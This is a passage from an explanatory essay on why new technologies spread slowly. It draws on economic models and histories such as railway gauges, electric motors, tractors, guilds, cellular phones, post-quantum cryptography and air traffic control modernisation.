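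Subsidies work best early. In Arthur's first model, a subsidy of just over 1 wins back buyers who naturally prefer B when A leads by 30 buyers, but it takes more than 8 when A leads by 100. Once a standard is established, a guarantee can cost less than a subsidy. Suppose a government or a large company promised up to 8.9 to each of the 100 users who moved and found themselves alone. If all of them believed the promise, they would all move, and the guarantor would pay nothing.

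Taxes can serve the same purpose as subsidies, and Aghion and colleagues simulated how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean car technology to overtake dirty technology. Because past research shapes new research, a tax that shifts a firm's research toward clean technology now also makes its clean research more productive later, so the firm then needs less incentive to continue.

A large buyer can move many users at once. A buyer in charge of 46 of the 100 users could order them all onto the new standard. Each would get only 5.5 at first, but every remaining user would then do better by switching too. The companies behind the AV1 video format were in a similar position, since together they controlled popular browsers and some of the largest video services. But a large buyer can also start a lock-in while considering only its own needs, as the US Navy did with its reactors.

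David therefore advised governments to keep several options open for longer than impatient firms would like, and to pay for better information about each, rather than pick winners. The drawback is that users go without the benefits of a common standard in the meantime.

### When a standard speeds things up

Those benefits can make even an inferior standard better than none. In Arthur's second example, 100 buyers get a total payoff of 1,495 from the inferior technology and would get 1,885 from the better one. If they split evenly, they get only 1,190, because neither technology is used enough to become good. A fixed standard also lets people improve one part of a system without consulting the makers of the others. The inventor of a better washing machine does not have to negotiate with the power company, because the voltage and the plug are already settled.

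Reactors also gain from repetition. The World Nuclear Association reports that a reactor connected to the grid in China in 2025 took 62 months to build, while one in India took 163, and it associates the Chinese speed with standardised designs built in series. Two reactors in two countries prove little by themselves, but the difference is consistent with builders learning from repetition.

In computer simulations for his 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, Cowan found that the faster a technology improves with use, the sooner a market commits to one design and the more likely that design is to be inferior. Trying several designs is therefore most useful at the beginning, before experience with one has made the others look worse than they are.

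## Why do old equipment and old standards last so long?

A factory owner who has paid for a steam engine cannot recover the money by switching it off, so replacing it saves money only when the full cost of a new machine, including its purchase price, is lower than the cost of running the old one. The economist Wilfred Salter set out this rule in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). Puffert calls this persistence of old equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only until the equipment wears out. For a power station or a railway, that can take many decades.

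### When replacement pays

Suppose an old plant costs 60 per unit to run, while a new one would cost 35 to run plus 30 to cover the capital, or 65 in total. The owner of the old plant will keep it, but a newcomer would build the new kind. Both kinds therefore operate at once, and the average factory is always behind the best one. A survey that finds obsolete machines in half of an industry's factories is therefore no evidence that anything is obstructing better machines.

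If the full cost of a new plant falls by 5% a year, it drops to 61.75 after one year and 58.66 after two, at which point replacing the old plant saves money. If it falls by only 1% a year, the owner would wait eight years. Faster progress shortens this kind of delay, which supports Vinge's reply to More that people will scrap even expensive equipment if the new technology is good enough.

Expecting progress can also justify waiting, as it did for the workshop whose machine kept getting cheaper. Suppose the new plant costs 200 per unit of yearly output, and interest and wear take 15% of that each year, which gives the earlier figure of 30. If the same plant will be 5% cheaper next year, someone who buys today also loses 10 in resale value. The full cost then starts at 75, and replacement pays after five years instead of two. Faster progress still shortens the wait, from eleven years at 1%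 a year to four years at 10%. At each of these rates, the owner waits three years longer than one who ignores the coming fall in price.

### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share was only slightly more than half in the early 1920s and more than three-quarters by 1929.

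*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors had to replace. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Because long shafts wasted power, builders packed the machines close together on several floors and put them where the shafts could reach them.

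At first, many firms used a large electric motor to turn the old shafts. Some then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Both changes saved some power, but power was a small part of most manufacturers' costs. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in a light single-storey building, and use the space overhead for cranes. Devine cites an engineer who reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same machines and workers.

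The replacement rule explains much of the wait. Using a motor to turn the old shafts saved too little to justify scrapping a good engine, and the designs that saved more often required a new building. David notes that the fastest-growing industries, such as tobacco, metal products and transport equipment, were best placed to use these designs because they were building new factories anyway. Electricity also became cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design a factory without shafts.

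Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David found that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of this acceleration. This is a correlation, and other improvements arrived in the same years. But it fits More's observation about business computers, which, like electric motors, did little for productivity until firms reorganised around them.

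Few of these causes obstructed change the way a refused licence does. A manufacturer in 1905 who kept a ten-year-old steam engine was probably making a sensible decision. A law against steam engines would have brought electric motors into factories sooner, but not the knowledge of how to use them.

### How much of a long adoption lag is friction?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than twenty years for personal computers, and countries generally adopted newer technologies sooner after invention. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

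The decline in adoption lags may be partly a product of the data, which end in 2003. Nobody could have observed a lag of more than twenty years for a technology invented in 1983. A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first used a technology, while falling further behind in how much they used it.

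An adoption lag includes the years in which a technology was too crude or expensive to be worth buying, so even a lag of 45 years may not be evidence of strong friction. The tractor shows how long those years can last. Fewer than one American farm in twenty had a tractor in 1920, and fewer than one in four did in 1940. Historians have blamed this slow adoption on farmers' caution, small farms and a lack of credit.

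In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether these obstacles were necessary to explain the slow spread of tractors. They built a model of American farming from 1910 to 1960 in which farmers know everything relevant, can borrow freely and always choose the cheaper method. When they put in the actual changes in wages and tractor quality, tractors spread in the model about as slowly as they had in reality.

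Wages matter because horses take more labour than a tractor. Suppose a given amount of work takes 100 hours of labour and $40 in feed and other expenses with horses, or 40 hours and $70 in expenses with a tractor. At 40 cents an hour, the total cost is $80 with horses and $86 with the tractor. At 60 cents, it is $100 with horses and $94 with the tractor. Farm wages were low for most of the 1920s and 1930s and rose quickly after 1940, when horses disappeared from most farms.

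Tractors also became more capable between 1910 and 1940. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2018) shows that they spread quickly at first, but only for the few tasks they could do. Early models could pull a plough or help with the wheat harvest, but they could not work between rows of growing maize. General-purpose tractors that could do so appeared in the 1920s. Measuring adoption across all farms from the date of the first tractor therefore includes many farms where tractors could not yet have done most of the work.

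Friction may still have slowed adoption. Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, argued that in 1929 many Corn Belt farmers had enough land to justify a tractor but had not bought one. In the 1930s, government price supports and loans reduced their risk and helped them to buy. Manuelli and Seshadri's model can explain the national curve without friction, but it does not rule out friction on particular farms. The model also takes the improvement in tractors as given, though manufacturers might have improved them sooner if farmers had bought more of them earlier.

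Product development, changing wages and equipment that was not yet worth scrapping therefore account for some unknown part of the average 45-year lag.

### When the parts have to match

Worn railway track is harder to change than a worn-out steam engine, because the new rails have to fit the existing trains. Puffert points out that none of the equipment from the early nineteenth-century railways is still in use, but the gauge, or distance between the rails, is. The engineer George Stephenson copied the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal wagons he knew near Newcastle. Most later engineers would have preferred a wider gauge, but railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, and each new line had to connect with its neighbours.

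Old equipment is harder to replace when different people own parts of the same system. British railways carried coal in wagons of about ten tons long after critics had recommended larger ones. Mining companies and merchants owned many of the wagons, while mines, docks and railways owned the equipment for loading and moving them. Anyone who paid for a larger wagon would have needed the other owners to rebuild their equipment, and much of the saving would have gone to those owners. Puffert considers this a strong example of inefficiency. Van Vleck (1997) argued instead, in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, that small wagons suited small local merchants and saved money on deliveries by road.

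Most railways in the American South used a gauge of 5 feet, while the rest of the country mostly used standard gauge or a gauge within half an inch of it. Freight moving between the regions had to change trains, unless workers lifted the wagons and swapped the wheels underneath. The difference mattered less while most southern traffic stayed in the South or left through its ports. As trade with the North grew, two large railways converted on their own, the Illinois Central in 1881 and the Mobile and Ohio in 1885, which put pressure on their competitors to do the same.

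The remaining companies agreed in early 1886 to change together. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both. In the weeks before the change, crews hammered in spikes to mark the rail's new position and pulled out some of the spikes that held it in place. On 31 May and 1 June, they moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track, while workshops adjusted the wheels of engines and wagons.

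In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, Gross (2020) used freight records from the cartel of southern railways and steamship companies. After the gauge change, a large share of the freight moved from steamships to railways on the same routes, but total shipments and prices stayed about the same. Gross argues that the cartel explains both the quick agreement and the unchanged prices. Its members were willing to invest jointly because they could expect to keep the benefits, and they had little reason to pass the savings on to customers.

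The South kept a separate gauge for twenty years after the Civil War. Little of that delay was due to the physical work, which took two days after a few months of preparation. For some of that time, it was sensible to wait for more traffic. The rest of the delay came from the same coordination problem that the 100 users faced, and solving it required an organisation that could commit nearly all the railways at once.

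### Committees that cannot agree

A group that wants to change its standard must first agree on a new one, and members who own rival designs may each hold out for their own. Suppose two firms sit on a committee that decides by consensus. The firm whose design wins will earn 10 and the other will earn 4, and each month without a standard costs each firm 0.5. Winning is worth 6 more than losing, so holding out for another month is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-twelve chance that the rival will give in. If each firm gives in with exactly that chance each month, they take about six months on average to agree. Their combined loss from the delay is then 6, as much as the difference between winning and losing. If the winner would earn 16 instead of 10, the expected delay doubles to about a year.

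Timothy Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether conflicts of interest slow the setting of standards. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business, its committees came to take much longer to finish a standard. Simcoe compared committees with more and fewer participants from companies. He also compared binding standards with the organisation's advisory documents, which people have little reason to fight over. Greater commercial participation went with longer delays for the standards, which suggests that conflicts of interest, and not harder technical problems alone, caused much of the slowdown.

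Delay can help the better design win, because a firm with a much better design has more reason to hold out for it. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), Farrell and Simcoe found that this benefit does not always justify the wait. Choosing a design at random can be better, as can having a neutral party break the deadlock, even if that party does not know which design is best.

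### Replacing the internet's cryptography

When the United States needed new encryption standards, a government agency chose them. When a browser connects to a website, it has to agree on a secret key with the site and check that the site is genuine. Both steps have long relied on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. No such computer exists yet, but someone can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists, which endangers anything that must stay secret for many years.

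The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent eight years publicly evaluating replacements. According to *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026), NIST selected four algorithms in 2022 and finished the first three standards in August 2024. Much of that time was probably unavoidable, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

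The new way of agreeing on a key then spread very quickly. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had turned it on for all its customers in 2022, before the standard was final. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) reports that in early 2024 the new method was used in 2% of connections to Cloudflare that ran the latest version of the web's encryption protocol. By April 2026, the share was over 65% of human traffic, according to Cloudflare (2026). The two figures count slightly different things, but that cannot explain such a large rise.

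Compatibility explains much of the speed at which post-quantum encryption has spread. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* notes that both the browser and the server must support the new method. But they start every connection by looking for a method they share, and can fall back on an old one. The first to add the new method can therefore still connect with everyone else, unlike a southern railway that changed its gauge alone. A few companies also make most browsers and host much of the web, so a change in their default settings reaches millions of people without requiring them to make a decision.

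The share of traffic makes adoption look more widespread than it is, because popular websites account for most visits. Studies that count websites, servers or organisations find much less.

| What was counted | Reported in | Share with the new key agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human connections to Cloudflare | December 2026 | 73% (GeekRadar) |
| 684,494 popular web domains | July 2026 | 49% (*Mind the Gap*) |
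| Web services of British organisations | August 2026 | 44% (*Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*) |
| Mail services of British organisations | August 2026 | 6.4% (*Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*) |
| Organisations with web servers | November 2026 | 11% (Haque and colleagues) |
| Organisations with directory servers | November 2026 | 5.4% (Haque and colleagues) |

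*Mind the Gap* (2026) followed the same domains over time. The share using post-quantum encryption by default rose from 31% in July 2025 to 47% in November, but only to 49% by the following March. This pattern suggests that a few large hosts changed a setting and that the owners of the remaining sites mostly did nothing. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) found that, among British services with post-quantum encryption, a single provider ran 70% of the web services and 98% of the mail services. In *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) looked at organisations of every size and found less than 5% support in five other kinds of service, including email and remote access. Many organisations also keep an older version of the encryption protocol, TLS, which *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum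 Readiness of Internet* (2026) attributes to old operating systems, business software and devices with built-in computers.

The method for checking a website's identity is harder to upgrade. The British study found no website with the new kind of identity certificate. Cloudflare explains that these certificates add work but no security until a quantum computer is close, since nobody can impersonate a website in the past. Once the danger is real, owners must add the new method and switch off the old one, because an attacker could exploit the old one for as long as a system accepts it. Switching it off shuts out old browsers, and owners must then replace any passwords it may have exposed. They also depend on their suppliers to do the same. Cloudflare expected all this to take "years, not months".

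The new signatures are also larger, which would slow the start of a connection. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) describes a more compact certificate that Cloudflare has tested with Google's Chrome browser and hopes to be ready to issue by March 2027. Cloudflare still needs approval before Chrome will trust the certificates. Some devices have the old method built into their chips, and the NSA (2026), the American agency that protects the government's most sensitive networks, warned that these may need expensive new hardware.

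### What urgency can speed up

Official deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption have moved closer. The earlier federal target was 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), requires agencies' most important systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signing data by the end of 2031. National security systems have separate rules. New commercial ones must support the new algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot support them (NSA, 2026).

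Some companies then moved much faster. On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but they set no common date. Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Even so, the two companies now planned to finish their own move in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", and sooner for critical systems.

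The replacement rule can explain why new information alone would change when an owner replaces equipment. Suppose an old system costs 60 a year to run and a new one costs 65, including capital, and a successful attack on the old one would cost its owner 1,000. If the chance of an attack is 0.2% a year, the expected loss is 2 a year and the owner keeps the old system. If he learns that the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 20 and he should replace it at once. Attacks also harm customers and other organisations, so an owner who counts only his own losses will wait too long. This is a good reason for official deadlines.

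The new dates imply that technical limits did not set the old ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI can finish by mid-2027, they could presumably have planned from the start to finish well before the end of the decade by putting more people on the work. But the dates are still plans, and both companies are young, rich and used to changing their software. A hospital with twenty-year-old equipment, by contrast, may have to wait for a supplier to write an update, or for money to buy new machines, however worried it is.

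Hurrying also has risks. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It found no practical attack, but Otto reports that the company was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. An organisation that builds today's algorithms permanently into its hardware could have to replace the hardware again. Many connections combine an old algorithm with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA also advises buying systems with enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms later. The extra capacity makes the new equipment more expensive but the next replacement cheaper.

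## How do incumbents and rules keep new technology out?

Incumbents who want to stop competitors from adopting a new technology usually need help from outside the market. A factory owner who just keeps an old steam engine does not stop competitors from buying electric motors. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, lists the usual means of blocking new technology: licensing, safety rules, tariffs, strikes and sabotage.

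### Few losers and many winners

Suppose a new machine would cost 1,000 craftsmen $10,000 a year each and save ten million customers $5 a year each. The customers would gain $50 million a year and the craftsmen would lose $10 million. A craftsman might well give $500 to a campaign against the machine, but hardly any customer would write a letter to save $5, especially as he would get the saving without writing. The craftsmen may therefore keep the machine out, although this costs the country $40 million a year. If the machine were adopted and each customer paid $1 a year to compensate the craftsmen, nobody would lose. But Mokyr (1997) points out in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that direct compensation is rare, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses.

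In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson based a theory of national decline on this imbalance. Groups take a long time to organise and seldom disband, so a country at peace gradually accumulates what Olson called "distributional coalitions", which seek a larger share of existing wealth. Econlib gives the example of steel producers who win limits on imports, after which other industries form lobbies too. According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021), such coalitions make decisions slowly and reduce a society's capacity to adopt new technologies. On this theory, friction slows progress more and more as a country ages.

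Olson's theory implies that a country will grow quickly after a war or a dictatorship has destroyed its coalitions. West Germany and Japan did so after 1945, while Britain, whose institutions survived, grew more slowly. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, tested the theory on rich OECD countries and found support for it. But West Germany and Japan also had ruined factories to rebuild and American methods to copy, so they would probably have grown quickly even if their coalitions had survived.

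The theory also allows for large groups that welcome new technology. Mokyr notes that German and Swedish unions joined efforts to raise productivity after 1945. They had so many members that the benefits to those members outweighed the costs.

Owners of machines resist less often than Olson's theory might suggest. When steam engines made water mills obsolete in Lancashire, the mill owners lost money on their mills but could buy steam engines. A fifty-year-old weaver, however, cannot sell his skill and buy another. Mokyr therefore expects the strongest resistance from skilled workers in mid-career, and from firms that cannot get the money or the licence to switch.

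Workers with strong motives to resist new machines did not always succeed. British handloom weavers rioted against the power loom in the 1820s but failed to slow its spread, while farm labourers who attacked threshing machines at about the same time did slow theirs. Cloth workers had more success against the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. A law of 1551 banned it, officials enforced the ban until late in the eighteenth century, and Parliament repealed the law only in 1809. Mokyr concludes that Britain led the Industrial Revolution because its government consistently sided with innovators, despite plenty of resistance to them.

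### Can a whole continent ban an invention?

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no country had stayed at the forefront of technology for long. Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, attributes this to a continuing political struggle in which a single defeat for innovators is enough to end a country's lead. Suppose that in each generation the innovators' opponents have a one-in-ten chance of gaining permanent control. After twenty generations, the chance that the country is still inventive is about 12%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

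In Mokyr's simulations, a single economy always ends in stagnation, but a group of competing economies can avoid it. Suppose ten states decide independently whether to ban an invention, and each is 70% likely to do so. The chance that all ten ban it is less than 3%. An inventor can move to a state that allows the invention, and Vinge argued that bans elsewhere then only give that state an advantage. David Hume argued similarly in 1742 that neighbouring independent states try to match one another's improvements and limit one another's power.

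The history of the printing press only partly supports the argument that political division helps inventors. In 1772 the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts. By about 1800, Earl Stanhope had built an iron press in England, where the Basel printers could not stop him. But Mokyr also reports that printers' guilds kept printing technology unchanged for roughly three centuries, until the Industrial Revolution. Guilds were strong in most of Europe, so the states' decisions were far from independent. Political division helps an inventor only if some state has different interests from the rest.

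### When rulers fear for their power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that the threat to a new technology comes from people who have power and expect the technology to take that power away. They doubt that people block a technology just because it would reduce their income. People who lose income but have no power cannot block it, and people whose power is safe can let it in and tax the gains.

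In their model, a ruling monopolist must decide whether to block a rival's better technology. He blocks it if

(q − s)T + π − sR > C

where q is his chance of staying in power if he blocks the technology and s is his chance if he allows it. T is the income that comes with power, π is his profit from the old technology, R is the tax he could collect from the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

Let T be 100, π 10, R 20 and C 5. If he is certain to keep power either way, the left side is 10 − 20 = −10, which is less than C, so he allows the technology and taxes it. If allowing it would cut his chance of keeping power from 90% to 60%, the left side is 30 + 10 − 12 = 28, which is more than C, so he blocks it. He does so even though the threat to his profit is the same in both cases.

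Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites resisted industrialization where they feared it would weaken their political power. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany 5,856 km, while the Austrian Empire had 1,357 km and Russia 501 km. Landowners in all four stood to lose from industry because it drew workers off the land, but those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and did not resist. In Russia and Austria, rulers feared that railways and factories would lead to revolution. Russia changed its policy after its defeat in the Crimean War showed the danger of falling behind.

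The railway figures are weak evidence by themselves, because Russia was also poorer than Britain and would have built fewer railways under any government. The statements of fearful officials are better evidence of motive, but they do not show how much track the fear prevented. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call their explanation of the differences between these countries speculative. Their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), adds that elites who face strong political competition are also unlikely to block change, and that the most obstructive rulers have few competitors but still feel insecure.

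### Did craft guilds hold technology back?

Guilds are a difficult case for Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that lost income alone does not lead people to block technology. A guild was an association of the masters of one craft in one town, and in many places nobody else could legally practise the craft. Its members had political power in their town and mainly wanted to protect their income. But they could not tax a producer in the next town or easily share in an outsider's profits, so a ban was often their only protection. The argument works best for a government with broad powers to tax.

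Mokyr describes three ways guilds came to obstruct innovation. They fixed prices, so an inventor with a cheaper process could not undersell anyone. They prescribed procedures, which could make a new process illegal. And they limited their trades to people who had spent years learning the old methods. In the 1560s, for example, three Paris coppersmiths invented a better helmet, but only the armourers had the right to make defensive weapons, and King Charles IX had to overrule them. In 1855 the Viennese cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. A court rescued his business by making it an "Imperial privileged factory".

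The historian S. R. Epstein defended the guilds in the 1990s. A new apprentice costs his master more than he produces, and the master recovers this money only if the apprentice stays on once he is useful. Epstein argued that guilds, by enforcing apprenticeship contracts, made it worthwhile to pass on unwritten skills. Journeymen, who had finished their apprenticeships but were not yet masters, then carried techniques from town to town. Epstein also argued that guild secrecy rewarded inventors, much as a patent would. Mokyr accepts that guilds spread knowledge but thinks that in the end they threatened inventors more often than they protected them.

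Sheilagh Ogilvie, the leading critic of this defence, draws on thousands of observations from across Europe in *The European Guilds* (2019). She argues that guilds lasted so long because they benefited their members and the rulers who sold them privileges, even though they harmed everyone else. Apprenticeship also existed in crafts and places without guilds, and many guilds did little to check the quality of training. They excluded most women, Jews and migrants, however skilled. In her account, guilds accepted innovations that suited their members and opposed those that threatened them.

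Both readings fit a guild that spread small improvements within its craft but resisted anything that made the craft unnecessary. Ogilvie's case is stronger on the overall effect, because apprenticeship also existed without guilds, which shows that other institutions could provide the same benefits. England and the Netherlands, where guilds were comparatively weak, also became the most advanced economies in Europe. But they differed from their neighbours in trade and government too, so weak guilds can explain only part of their lead.

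### What did the late arrival of the mobile phone cost?

Engineers at Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, conceived the cellular telephone in 1947. Earlier mobile telephones relied on one powerful transmitter per city, so each call occupied a channel across the whole city. Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that Manhattan could carry only three calls at once in the main frequency band. A cellular system divides the city into small areas, or cells, with weaker transmitters, so calls a few cells apart can use the same frequency. The first commercial system in the United States opened in Chicago in 1983.

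Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* blames the delay on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, though its estimate of four decades is too long. The FCC turned down AT&T's first request in 1947, left a 1958 request unanswered for ten years, and reserved many channels for television stations that never opened. But the technology to build a cellular system did not exist in 1947, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Engel, who helped design AT&T's system, writes that key components, including the earliest microprocessors, were still in the laboratory in the late 1960s.

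The twelve years of delay after AT&T gave the FCC a full design in December 1971 are harder to excuse. Television broadcasters did not want to give up their unused channels. Small companies that ran the old mobile services feared for their business, and so did Motorola, which sold them their radios. Motorola had misjudged its interests, since it later became one of the largest makers of mobile phones. The opponents were few and well organised, while the people who would make up the 42 million subscribers of 1996 did not yet know they would want a mobile phone.

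The FCC hesitated over whether to give AT&T a monopoly on cellular service, exclude it or let it compete. In 1981 the FCC settled on two licences per market, according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025). Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated that the FCC's indecision had delayed cellular service by seven to ten years.

Hausman estimated the cost of the delay from how much more customers would have paid for the service than they were charged. Using data from the thirty largest American cities between 1989 and 1993, he estimated that a 1% rise in price reduced the number of subscribers by about 0.5%. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it reaches zero when the price has roughly tripled. The average subscriber paid $48.84 a month, so the keenest would have paid about $96 more a month and the average one about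 $48 more. For 42 million subscribers, that comes to about $24 billion a year, which matches Hausman's lower estimate of $24.2 billion.

Hausman's higher estimate, $49.8 billion a year, assumes a demand curve on which some customers would pay almost any price. The value under the whole curve is infinite, so he counted only the part since 1985. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about $5 billion to $94 billion.

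Hausman then used the higher estimate to calculate what Americans lost in 1983, assuming they could have had the service ten years earlier.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

He estimated that the delay cost close to $100 billion in total. An earlier study by Jeffrey Rohlfs and colleagues estimated about $85 billion.

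Even the lowest figure in the table is probably too high. Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist, pointed out in a published comment that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, as in Hausman's method, the handset adds $72 a month at the 1983 price and $7 at the 1991 price. With service at $49, the monthly cost would have been $121 instead of $56, more than double. An earlier start might have made handsets cheaper sooner, but hardly enough to bring them down to 1990s prices by 1983. Rosston also noted that a decision in the mid-1970s would have given each city a single operator, so the delay brought some competition. The economist Ariel Pakes distrusted Hausman's statistical model but found a yearly loss of around $20 billion believable.

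Other countries provide a rough check on the length of the delay. Japan began cellular service in 1979 and Scandinavia in 1981, so the United States was about four years behind the leader. Hausman's estimate of a ten-year delay assumes that service could have begun in 1973, when no country offered it. If the delay was nearer four years, and the early phones were expensive, the loss was probably tens of billions of dollars at most. That is still a large loss for a delay that brought consumers so little. Hausman had testified for telephone companies in another dispute with the FCC, and Rosston worked for the FCC when he replied, so neither was neutral.

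The FCC's rules held back other services besides the mobile phone. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002) compares a period of lighter regulation with what a statistical model predicts under the stricter rules. It estimates that firms would have introduced 62% more services over the whole study period if the rules had not applied. A count of services gives equal weight to a mobile phone and a minor billing option, so the loss to customers may have been larger or smaller than 62%.

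### When institutions grow up around a technology

The opponents of the mobile phone were defending particular businesses. A technology in use for long enough also shapes taxes, training, laws and towns, which then support it even when nobody campaigns for it. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) uses this process to explain why economies kept burning fossil fuels when cleaner methods seemed to be available at little or no extra cost.

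As more people bought cars, cars became cheaper and filling stations spread. Governments built roads, often with money from petrol taxes, so more driving funded more roads. Families moved to suburbs they could reach only by car, and then voted for better roads. Engineers trained for the car industry, and regulators designed rules around petrol engines. Unruh called the result a "techno-institutional complex", in which each part makes the others harder to change.

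This differs from the lock-in of the 100 users who were waiting for one another to change standard. A guarantee or a converter could let them switch because nothing else was stopping them. In Unruh's account, a cheaper electric car would still face mechanics trained on engines, a government that depends on petrol tax, and a shortage of chargers.

Some cleaner methods may have been less attractive than they seemed. Insulation that pays for itself in an engineer's calculation also takes up the owner's time and may not work as well as expected. Carbon lock-in has also proved weaker than Unruh's argument might suggest. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, and about half of the new cars sold in China are now electric or plug-in hybrid. Governments did much to bring this about by guaranteeing prices for solar power in Germany and subsidizing electric cars in China. The institutions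 that support an old technology can therefore be redirected to support a new one, though this took decades, and the world still gets most of its energy from fossil fuels.

### Why is air traffic control so hard to modernise?

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes air traffic control as stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The American system is slightly more modern than this suggests, since it had replaced the main computers at its high-altitude control centres by 2015. But in 2025 many American controllers still passed paper strips to one another, and some equipment used floppy disks. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed 51 of the country's 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable and another 54 as potentially unsustainable. In April 2025 controllers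 responsible for Newark airport lost radar and radio contact with aircraft for about 90 seconds.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried before to replace the air traffic control system it runs. In 1988 it hired IBM to build the Advanced Automation System, a single new system for most of its controllers. The FAA kept changing its requirements, IBM underestimated the work the software required, and in 1994 the FAA cancelled most of the project after spending more than $2 billion. A later programme, NextGen, relied on satellite navigation and digital messages, so airlines had to buy new equipment for their aircraft. The equipment on aircraft and the FAA's matching equipment on the ground were each of little use until the other was installed.

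Part of the difficulty in modernising air traffic control is technical, because the FAA cannot switch off the old system while it installs a new one. But Congress sets the budget year by year, which makes long projects hard to plan. Most of the equipment money goes on keeping old systems working. When the FAA wants to merge control centres, members of Congress defend the ones in their districts.

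A 2017 bill in Congress would have moved air traffic control to a non-profit corporation that could charge fees and borrow money. Most large airlines and the controllers' union supported it, but owners of private aircraft feared higher fees and lobbied hard against it, and the full House never voted on it. This fits Olson's theory well, since a small group stood to lose much more per person than the average passenger stood to gain. Canada had made the same change in 1996, and its controllers switched to electronic strips years before most American ones. But Canada has far less traffic, so the change might not have worked as well in the United States.

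The FAA is now trying again. In 2025 Congress approved $12.5 billion at once, instead of the usual yearly sums, and the FAA hired the contractor Peraton to manage the work. In January 2026 it chose two companies, RTX and Indra, to replace about 600 radars by the middle of 2028. The government aims to complete the whole system by the end of 2028, but has said it needs roughly $20 billion more. This funding removes one cause of the earlier failures for a few years. But the deadline is very ambitious for an agency that has missed so many, and the remaining money still depends on Congress.

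### When rules speed adoption

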